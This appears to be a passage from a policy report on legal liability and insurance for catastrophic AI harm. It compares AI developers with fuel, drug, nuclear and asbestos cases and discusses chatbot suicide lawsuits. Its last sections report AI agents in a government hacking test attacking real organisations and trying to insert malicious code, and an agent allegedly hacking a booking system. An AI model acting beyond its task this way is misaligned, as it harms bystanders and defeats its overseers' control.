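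In an executive order of April 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to act against such laws (*The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*). The Justice Department sued New York and Vermont the next month. In a later court filing, it accused New York of having "declared war" on the country's energy suppliers.

Vermont's case was still pending in early September, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A lawyer for a farmers' group that supports the law told the judge that the law was a one-time charge to help Vermonters adapt (NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*). New York made much the same argument and lost. Vermont is in the same federal appeals circuit, so its judge must also follow the 2021 decision. Vermont can still argue that its act is different because it charges for costs the state has actually estimated, but the objection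 that those costs come from worldwide emissions would still apply.

Some other states are still pursuing climate cost recovery. Gravel2Gavel reports that Maryland's legislators overrode a veto to order a study of the state's climate costs, and that New Jersey's have been considering a cost-recovery law. A study alone doesn't require fuel companies to pay anything, so they have much less to challenge in court than they would with a cost-recovery law.

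Congress could make these disputes irrelevant by shielding fuel companies from climate lawsuits. Republicans introduced bills to do so in September 2026, according to Inside Climate News. Like the federal AI bills, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Congress gave gun makers such protection in 2005, and it could protect fuel companies even if Boulder wins at the Supreme Court. Boulder would then lose before any court had decided whether the companies deceived the public.

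### A claim against a power company in Germany

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. In 2015, he sued the German power company RWE under a rule of German property law that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property, even before it does damage. Heede's early estimate was that RWE accounted for 0.47% of the world's industrial emissions since the 18th century, so Lliuya asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000.

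On 28 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could, in principle, have to pay its share of such costs. RWE had argued that it was only one of countless emitters and that German law had permitted its power stations. The court held that neither these points nor the distance between Germany and Peru ruled out a claim.

The court dismissed Lliuya's claim because the danger to his house was too small. A court-appointed expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to damage the building seriously. The court did not reject the claim over causation, responsibility for users or which government may decide. It never took evidence on how much RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger.

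The result depended heavily on where the claimant lives. A flood from the same lake killed at least 1,800 people in Huaraz in 1941, and a claim from a household closer to the river might have met the court's standard. The ruling is also a poor fit for an unlikely but enormous catastrophe, because a judge who asks whether one house is likely to flood doesn't count the losses to the rest of the city.

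Lliuya avoided the obstacle that stopped New York partly because he sued the company in its home country, under that country's law. American judges similarly let victims of pollution from another state sue under the law of the state where the pollution originated. This approach would be much harder to use against a worldwide oil company, whose customers burn its fuel in nearly every country.

RWE also burned most of its coal in its own power stations, so the court in Hamm didn't have to decide whether a company answers for its customers' emissions. A Dutch case against Shell came closer to that question. In 2021, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030, and to make reasonable efforts to cut its customers' emissions by the same percentage. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit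 climate change, but found no scientific agreement on a percentage that would apply to a single company. It also thought a limit on customers' emissions might achieve nothing, because Shell could meet it by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which a competitor could then sell to the same drivers.

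## Whether liability can prevent a catastrophe too large to pay for

RWE could easily have paid the €17,000 that Lliuya asked for, but any AI developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost to the public is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. But no court can collect more than the company has, so the company expects to pay at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If a $3 billion safeguard would remove the danger, installing it would leave society $7 billion better off on average and the company $2 billion worse off.

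The company has even less reason to pay for measures that only limit the damage. A faster way to shut the model down might cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. That would save the public $5 billion on average but save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Even $1 trillion is probably more than the victims could collect. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and few investors would expect much from a developer that had just caused a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that AI start-ups own mostly algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that their staff can leave for competitors. He thinks commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion. In his view, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, most start-ups couldn't, and Anthropic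 and OpenAI might manage it if investors gave them more money.

Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 share sale and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. It could now probably pay $20 billion, but that is only 0.2% of $10 trillion.

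Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still stop the courts from working. This is why he wants to charge developers for near misses. Developers' managers and shareholders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the courts. But each of them would bear only a tiny part of the loss, and might make a fortune if the gamble succeeded.

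### The nuclear insurance pool

American power companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees the public some compensation and limits what the industry has to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money would be raised after an accident at a large reactor.

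| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers, in return for premiums from the owner | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry's limit is therefore about $16.3 billion. The amounts for site insurance and each reactor were still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. Reactor owners must prove every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner fails to pay after an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay instead and take a claim on the owner's property.

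This arrangement helps victims considerably, because the reactor's owner is liable for all the damage, even if a supplier caused the accident, and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. But the money could arrive slowly. No owner has to pay more than about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

No American accident has used up the site insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million. The Fukushima accident cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Victims would have to ask Congress to compensate them for damage above that limit.

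The act does more to compensate victims than to encourage safety. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and every owner would pay about $47 million per reactor, regardless of fault. The careless owner would also lose a valuable power station, which is probably the stronger deterrent. Critics call the limit a subsidy. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits it with encouraging private investment.

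Weil thinks a limit like this makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people. The limit does less harm for reactors than it would for AI, because regulators already know which precautions to require at a reactor.

Congress went further for contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy. The government pays all the damages for them, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal charges for knowingly breaking the rules. Such penalties could apply to AI developers too, since prosecutors don't have to wait for a catastrophe and insurance can't cover a manager's prison sentence.

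The act requires much less insurance for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts need at most $74 million and don't contribute to the pool, since a smaller reactor holds less radioactive material. Legislators couldn't safely assume that smaller AI companies pose less risk, because one of them might adapt a powerful model that someone else had trained.

### Asbestos trusts

The asbestos industry had no such pool. Asbestos fibres can cause lung disease and cancer decades after a worker breathes them in. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still a working business, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more.

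If the company had paid the first claimants in full, it would have had nothing left for people who hadn't yet fallen ill. Under the bankruptcy plan, it gave a trust much of its stock and a share of its future profits. Claimants could seek money only from the trust. The trust opened in 1988 and was short of cash within two years. In 2001, it reduced its payments to 5% of each claim's agreed value. Under the trust's 2002 rules, a typical claim for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, had an agreed value of $350,000, so the patient received $17,500.

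In 1994, Congress made this procedure available to other asbestos companies. In *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office counted 60 trusts with about $37 billion between them. They had paid $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, about $5,300 per claim, though many people claimed from several trusts.

As the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with a much weaker connection to asbestos. In many states, a solvent defendant had to pay the bankrupt companies' shares as well as its own. This helped victims but prevented very little harm, because the solvent companies learned what they owed long after workers had breathed in the dust.

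A trust would also work badly after a sudden catastrophe. Johns-Manville could go on selling other building materials and use the profits to pay people who fell ill years later. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the claims would arrive within a year or two, and the developer might have no customers left.

### The vaccine shortage

Parents blamed the whole-cell whooping cough vaccine, which doctors gave together with the diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, for brain damage in their children. They filed only nine lawsuits against its makers from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Lederle's production problems in 1984 led to a shortage, and federal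 officials advised doctors to postpone older children's booster doses.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for a compensation fund. An official table lists injuries known to follow particular vaccines and how soon they appear. A family whose child's injury matches the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and no family has to prove that the maker was careless. Compensation for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. Families have to apply to the fund before they can sue, and in *Bruesewitz* the Court held that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all.

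The fund has paid more than $5 billion, and manufacturers have kept making vaccines. Later research cast strong doubt on the claim that the old vaccine caused lasting brain damage, so the lawsuits had probably endangered its supply for no good reason, as they had with Bendectin.

This approach suits injuries that occur at a steady and fairly predictable rate. It could work for AI medical devices, but not for a catastrophe. If a billion people each paid a $12 annual tax to use AI, the fund would need more than 800 years to collect $10 trillion. Another difficulty, according to Tran, is that the public has a clear interest in other people's vaccinations but less reason to pay for the risks of a private company's AI.

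The fund also does little to make vaccines safer, since the tax is the same for a good vaccine as for a bad one. Congress could accept this because the FDA tests vaccines before they go on sale.

### Making AI companies pay for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes an AI liability pool with no fixed limit. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He took the idea from American insurance, where, if an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its customers. He notes that COVID cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about a thousand times the limit of the nuclear pool.

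Suppose five AI companies are worth $1 trillion each, and one releases the model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The victims could now collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Each of the four rivals would expect to lose $1 billion because of a model it doesn't control. The $3 billion safeguard, which the first company wouldn't buy by itself, would save the five companies $5 billion in expected losses, so they could all gain by sharing its cost.

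Friedman hopes that companies would therefore inspect one another, share safety research and agree on common standards. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law so they could do this legally. His proposal could also reduce the pressure to race, because a company would have a financial reason to help a careless rival.

However, the first company would still expect to lose $1 billion, so it has no more reason to be careful than before unless its rivals put pressure on it. They might not know about the danger, since developers guard the details of their models closely. Each might also hope that the other three would pay for the safeguard.

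Friedman would set each company's share of the bill by how risky it is, so that safer companies would pay less. But he suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how big a company is. A developer that spent $1 billion on better safeguards would owe as much as before unless the formula took the safeguards into account, which would require somebody to inspect them.

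The nuclear industry offers some evidence about pressure between companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and reports the results to their chief executives. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how well this worked. But a 1975 law already required owners to share the cost of accidents, and they did not set up the institute until after Three Mile Island. At the time, each owner stood to pay no more than $5 million per reactor, so the fear that another meltdown would close the whole industry was probably a stronger motive. AI companies would face much larger bills under Friedman's proposal, but they may still need a frightening accident before they cooperate as closely.

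A company might take more risks if it knew others would pay for part of the harm. Friedman's main answer is that others should pay only after the company at fault has run out of money. He would consider exceptions for a company whose failure would make everyone less safe, for example because it was close to a breakthrough in safety research. Every large developer would claim to qualify, so the exceptions could easily weaken the rule.

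Friedman acknowledges that his plan also requires a court to hold somebody liable first. If AI caused a catastrophe, investors might sell their shares in every AI company at once, leaving much less than $5 trillion to collect.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes other sources of money. One is an insurer that frontier developers would own together, sharing liability for whatever it couldn't pay. Catastrophe bonds could raise more. An investor who buys one earns interest, but loses some or all of the money invested if a specified disaster happens. These bonds can draw on much more money than insurance companies hold, but investors would first have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and developers know far more about that than investors do.

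Trout suggests that the government could charge developers for the part of the risk that nobody can insure. In the original example, a charge of $9 billion would cover the difference between the expected harm and what the company expects to pay. The company would then have reason to buy the $3 billion safeguard, provided that doing so reduced the charge. This works even for extinction, because the company pays beforehand. But officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If they put it at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, their estimate of the expected harm would be only $1 billion, and the charge would almost disappear.

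### What insurers cover

Insurance can't close the gap by itself. Trout reports that American property and casualty insurers had a combined $1.1 trillion or so of spare capital in 2023, which is 11% of the $10 trillion in the example. A company also has little reason to insure against losses it couldn't pay anyway. Full insurance would cost it at least $10 billion, while without insurance it expects to lose only $1 billion.

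In 2025, insurance brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI accidents that had happened so far, such as false statements by chatbots, even though few of them mentioned AI. Trout warned that these policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe. The policies also limited the payment for any single error, however many people sued over it.

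Insurers have since begun to exclude AI by name. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third excludes injury and damage from a business's products or completed work. A lawyer cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. Regulators had approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI damage, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

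Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about cover after an accident. In March 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that other insurers were selling separate AI policies or adding AI cover to existing ones, but it expected the gap between the risks and the available cover to widen.

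Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover even the $1.5 billion settlement of an ordinary copyright dispute. The company has also agreed to cover some other parties' losses without limit, so it might owe large sums even if victims never sued it directly.

Exclusions could still make AI safer. A hospital that can't insure against an AI system's errors may refuse to use it or demand better evidence from the developer. But insurers lose their reason to inspect a customer's safeguards once they no longer pay for the accidents. Trout would therefore require the largest developers to buy cover for catastrophes from a specialized insurer, preferably one they own together, and would forbid them to insure themselves alone. He works for a company that insures AI, but his proposal would leave routine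 accidents to the existing market.

### Research spending and medical implants

All these proposals assume that companies respond to the prospect of paying. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) by comparing liability costs with research spending at large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Where liability costs were low or moderate, higher costs went with more research, mostly on products rather than manufacturing methods. The average level of liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but very high levels reduced research.

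This pattern makes sense if moderate liability pushes a company to improve a product and extreme liability pushes it to drop the product. But the study can't show that the extra research prevented injuries, and businesses with high liability costs may differ from others in ways that also affect research. The study also covers ordinary products, such as machines and chemicals, whose makers could usually expect to survive a lawsuit.

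Medical implants offer stronger evidence of cause and effect, because a sudden change affected one group of products much more than others. In the 1980s, a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants containing Teflon from DuPont. Many broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. Women with silicone breast implants brought similar claims against silicone suppliers. DuPont won nearly all its cases, but its legal costs were far larger than its income from implants. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

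*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Patenting for implants fell by about 34% relative to the other devices, so a decline across the whole medical industry can't explain the drop. The suppliers' patenting of such materials did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business. The loss therefore fell on implant makers and future patients. In 1998, Congress protected most suppliers from such claims.

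Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, since some of the missing implants might have been useless or dangerous. But the case shows how one company's inability to pay can cause trouble for others. If a start-up's AI system injured hospital patients and the start-up went bankrupt, the patients might sue the developer of the underlying model. The developer could respond by testing its model more carefully for medical use, or, if hospitals brought in only 0.1% of its revenue, it might stop selling to medical start-ups.

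Neither study can show what AI developers would do about a catastrophe. The manufacturers and suppliers were responding to existing lawsuits, whereas no AI company has faced a claim for mass deaths.

### Years between sale and judgment

Liability payments take a long time to arrive. Merck settled most of the Vioxx claims eight years after the drug's approval. DES makers began selling the drug to prevent miscarriages 33 years before Sindell won the right to pursue her claim. Many of the people the Johns-Manville trust paid had worked with asbestos in the 1940s.

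The later a payment is due, the less it matters to a company today. If the company could earn 10% a year on its money, a $1 billion judgment due in eight years would be equivalent to paying about $470 million now, and one due in 33 years would be equivalent to paying only about $43 million. The managers who made the decision that led to the judgment may also have retired by then.

The delay would usually be shorter for AI. Asbestos and DES took decades to cause cancer, while a cyberattack can do its damage within hours. Investors also react before courts do. Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx, long before any jury had heard a case, because investors expected lawsuits as well as lost sales. A developer that worries about its share price may therefore respond to the first sign of serious harm.

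But AI changes quickly between that first sign and the judgment. A developer that replaces its main model every four months would release 24 models in eight years. If a court then decided that the company had monitored the first model carelessly, nobody would still be using that model or its monitoring system. The ruling would compensate the victims but provide little guidance for the latest model. Strict liability reduces this problem, because a developer would know, without waiting for a court to define reasonable care, that it had to pay.

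Expected damages can still deter a company that plans to be in business for decades, but they matter much less to one that expects competition over AI to be decided within three years. Its managers may think that by then it will be either rich enough to pay any judgment or bankrupt anyway. Friedman and Trout both describe strong pressure on developers to win the race, and neither a larger fine nor an earlier trial date would remove that pressure.

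### The RAND survey

In January and February 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, asked 24 experts on AI technology and policy how to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and can reconsider after learning what the group thinks. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results.

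The experts weren't optimistic about most of the measures, and by the last round they had become more doubtful that the measures were feasible. They gave the best ratings to voluntary safety standards and to incentives for finding and disclosing risks, neither of which requires a developer to pay for harm. They gave the worst ratings to stricter rules, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years.

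A measure with a low rating might still prevent a catastrophe, because the experts were also judging whether anyone could put it into practice. Politics has changed since they answered. Illinois made outside audits compulsory for large frontier developers in July 2026, and senators of both parties have proposed stricter federal rules.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for dangers in AI models, along with well-designed programs for disclosing what they find. A researcher could then report a flaw without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. This might help even with a catastrophe that no company could pay for, because someone could discover the danger in time to correct it.

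## Where the comparison of AI developers with fuel and drug companies breaks down

Gabriel Weil worked on climate policy and argued for a carbon tax before he wrote about AI. When Filan (2024) asked him in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* about a similar tax on dangerous AI models, Weil answered that climate change and AI risk are close to opposite problems.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can charge emitters by the tonne. But the owner of a flooded house can't trace the damage to any particular tonne, and would have to sue nearly everyone in the world. With AI, nobody knows how to measure the danger a model adds, but the people it harms may be able to find out which model harmed them. Weil therefore thinks governments should tax carbon and make AI developers liable.

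A tax on AI would need a unit, and the obvious one is the computing power used in training. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each train a model with the same computing power, but the first model will probably cause $100 million of harm and the second $900 million. A tax of $500 million on each would raise the right total, but overcharge the careful developer by $400 million and undercharge the careless one by the same amount. If the careless developer found a $50 million safeguard that prevented $600 million of the harm, its tax bill wouldn't change, but under strict liability it would save $600 million in damages. By contrast, a fuel company that pays a carbon tax of $50 a tonne always saves $50 million by cutting a million tonnes.

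Weil adds that if officials could measure a model's danger before release, they could decide whether to allow it. His argument is strongest for harm that has already happened. For catastrophes, he relies on punitive damages after near misses. A jury would have to base those damages on an estimate of the same danger he thinks is too hard to tax, though it would at least have evidence of an actual failure.

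### Fuel, drugs and AI

Weil's contrast concerns measurement and tracing, but the products also differ in other ways.

| Feature | Fuel | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable output | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Doses sold | Computing power and users, neither of which measures danger |
| Interchangeable units | Yes | Only if companies sell the same drug, as with DES | No |
| Records of use | Sales records, which can't link a tonne to a victim | Prescriptions and medical records, which may not survive for decades | Detailed logs if the developer runs the model, few if the user does |
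| Producer's control after sale | Almost none | It can warn doctors or withdraw the drug | It can monitor, change or switch off a model on its own servers, but not a downloaded copy |
| Can the product act by itself? | No | No | Yes, if it runs as an agent |
| Is harm the normal result of intended use? | Yes | No, usually a side effect in some patients | Usually not, apart from some job losses |
| What would have happened without the product | Rivals would have replaced some of the fuel | Patients would have gone untreated or taken something else | A criminal might have used another model, but an agent's unprompted attack wouldn't have happened |
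| Has the harm already occurred? | Yes, and it continues | Yes, by the time patients sue | Limited harms have, but a catastrophe hasn't |

Fuel does its damage when customers use it as intended, so a fuel company can do little to reduce the harm except sell less or pay to capture the carbon. An AI developer can often make its model safer without selling less. Making companies pay for the harm would therefore mostly raise the price of fuel, but it could make AI models safer.

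A developer that runs a model on its own servers also never hands the product over. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who sued the AI company xAI, alleging that its chatbot altered photographs of her to make sexually explicit images. Users wrote the requests, but she sued only the company. An oil company can point out that its customers burned the fuel, but if her allegation is true, xAI's own system made the images.

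AI resembles drugs more closely than fuel in some respects, since companies can test both AI and drugs before release and withdraw them afterwards. But unlike a pill, which contains the same chemical whoever prescribes it, a model behaves differently depending on its instructions, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it, so a test in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another. The harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, while an AI model can harm people who have never used one.

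Vermont and New York passed their climate laws after fossil-fuel companies had sold the fuel, so those laws can't change what the companies did. A law on AI could still prevent catastrophes, but legislators have no past AI catastrophe from which to learn what kind of harm to expect or how to divide the cost.

### What conversation logs prove

Victims often need the developer's logs to trace harm to a particular AI system. Families who blame chatbots for suicides are using such logs in court.

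In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas in the chatbot's messages.

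The company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases.

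*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. In February 2026, a California court put twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', under common management (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among them, of people aged between 16 and 48. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

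Adam's parents have evidence that the DES daughters lacked. They can show which product he used, when he used it and what it wrote to him. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his family. If that is right, the records also help show what the company could have known while he was alive.

The logs aren't enough to tell whether Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI argued that his full chat history shows that ChatGPT didn't cause his death. The Raines and OpenAI agree that the conversations took place but disagree about what they caused.

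Statistics might not settle the dispute either. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 100 people in a group of such users would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot, and that the chatbot prevents 30 of those deaths but causes 20 others, so that 90 people die. A study would find a lower death rate among users, and a court that required proof that the chatbot had doubled the risk would reject every claim, even though the chatbot had caused 20 deaths.

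Logs could help in those 20 cases. A record of a chatbot repeatedly talking a user out of telling his parents would be evidence about that user, whatever the chatbot's average effect on others. But a jury would still have to judge how much the messages had influenced someone who was already in danger. It would also see only conversations that ended badly, because families whose children the chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

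A family may find the chat logs on a relative's phone, but someone harmed by another person's use of a model needs the developer to disclose the logs or a court to order it. For example, a man killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his mother's estate complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full chat history. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

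### A terrorist who uses a model

Suppose a terrorist makes a biological weapon with help from a model running on the developer's servers. The logs would show his prompts and the model's responses, but not whether he would have succeeded without the model. That depends on uplift, which is how much easier or more likely the model made the attack.

Researchers can estimate uplift by giving volunteers harmless versions of the task and letting only some of them use the model. Suppose such a trial suggests that 2% of terrorist groups would succeed without the model and 3% with it. The model would then account for (3 − 2)/3, or a third, of the risk under the formula that courts use for drugs. Because that is less than half, the victims would fail to show that the model probably caused the attack.

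But the model might also encourage more groups to attempt an attack. If it raises the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the model accounts for two-thirds of them. A trial can't measure this effect, because the researchers choose how many volunteers take part.

In the Vioxx trials, researchers could count heart attacks among thousands of patients, but a court deciding whether an AI model contributed to a terrorist attack might have only one such attack to examine. The model's chat logs could be more useful than any clinical trial if they showed, for example, that the terrorist had been stuck for months until the model corrected his mistake. There could be no similar evidence about fuel, because no single tonne makes a decisive difference to a flood.

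A terrorist who uses an AI system to plan an attack is much more responsible for the resulting harm than a motorist who burns petrol. The motorist uses petrol legally and as the seller intended, while the terrorist commits a crime and breaks the developer's rules. However, a developer may be able to see what its customer is planning, which a petrol station can't. Opioid distributors are a closer comparison, because they could see unusually large orders and had a legal duty to report them.

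A woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A duty to warn the police about every suspicious user would be hard to carry out. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 million users are planning an attack. A filter that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce about 100,000 false alarms. A duty to refuse dangerous requests is easier to justify, because the developer can refuse everyone the filter flags without reporting any of them, and few innocent people need detailed help with a biological weapon.

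Even if a court held the developer liable, the developer might not be able to pay. In the interview with Filan, Weil said that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, a figure Filan took from American regulators, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. Damages for an attack that killed 100,000 people would come to $1 trillion at the same rate. Fuel companies cause enormous damage too, but it builds up over decades, so a government could collect compensation gradually from their profits.

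### An agent that attacks a stranger

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nobody had told them to do this or expressly forbidden it. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

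Suppose the reviewer had accepted the code and it had cost a hospital $50 million. Causation would be much easier to prove than in a climate case, because this attack wouldn't have happened without the agent. The hospital wouldn't need statistics to show that AI had increased its risk. After noticing unusual data transfers, AISI's staff searched the run records and linked 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two to a model from OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

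Investigators can also repeat an agent's task with one condition changed. For example, they could tell the model that its target is a real person and see whether it still attacks. A doctor can't rerun a patient's history without Vioxx to see whether the heart attack still happens, and climate scientists can rerun a heatwave under different conditions only in a simulation.

Records are useful only if somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests. In its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, the company found three. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. The company told the affected organisations. Without that notice, a victim who didn't know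 that AI was involved would have had little reason to ask for the records.

It is harder to say who should pay. Anthropic trained the model, but AISI deliberately allowed internet access and had the filters that block hacking turned off. In some runs, mistaken instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, but says the agent sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions.

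Repeating the task wouldn't settle how to divide the damages between the developer and the tester. Suppose an agent attacks in 20 of 100 runs with the filters off and in 1 of 100 with them on. The tester's decision to turn the filters off then accounts for 95% of the risk. But there would be no attacks without the model, so the developer accounts for 100%. These shares add up to 195% because most of the attacks needed both the model and the tester's decision. A court would have to decide how careful the developer and the tester should each have been.

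Weil told Filan that in most American states, a victim such as a hospital can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which can then recover part of it from the others. Weil would apply the same rule when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it.

Customers may share some of the blame for harm from ordinary use. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The customer chose the goal but not the method, whereas a motorist knows that driving burns petrol.

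An employee who breaks the rules to get a job done is a closer comparison. Employers generally have to pay for the harm, even if they had forbidden what the employee did. Applied to AI, however, this rule would make the business that uses an agent liable, but not necessarily the agent's developer.

Under current law, the victim would probably have to prove that the developer was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its developers strictly liable. But the victim might not have to explain how the model works. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court could reason similarly about an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, at least if nobody had turned off its safeguards.

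A large developer could easily pay the hospital's $50 million, but it might not be able to pay if the code had spread to thousands of hospitals.

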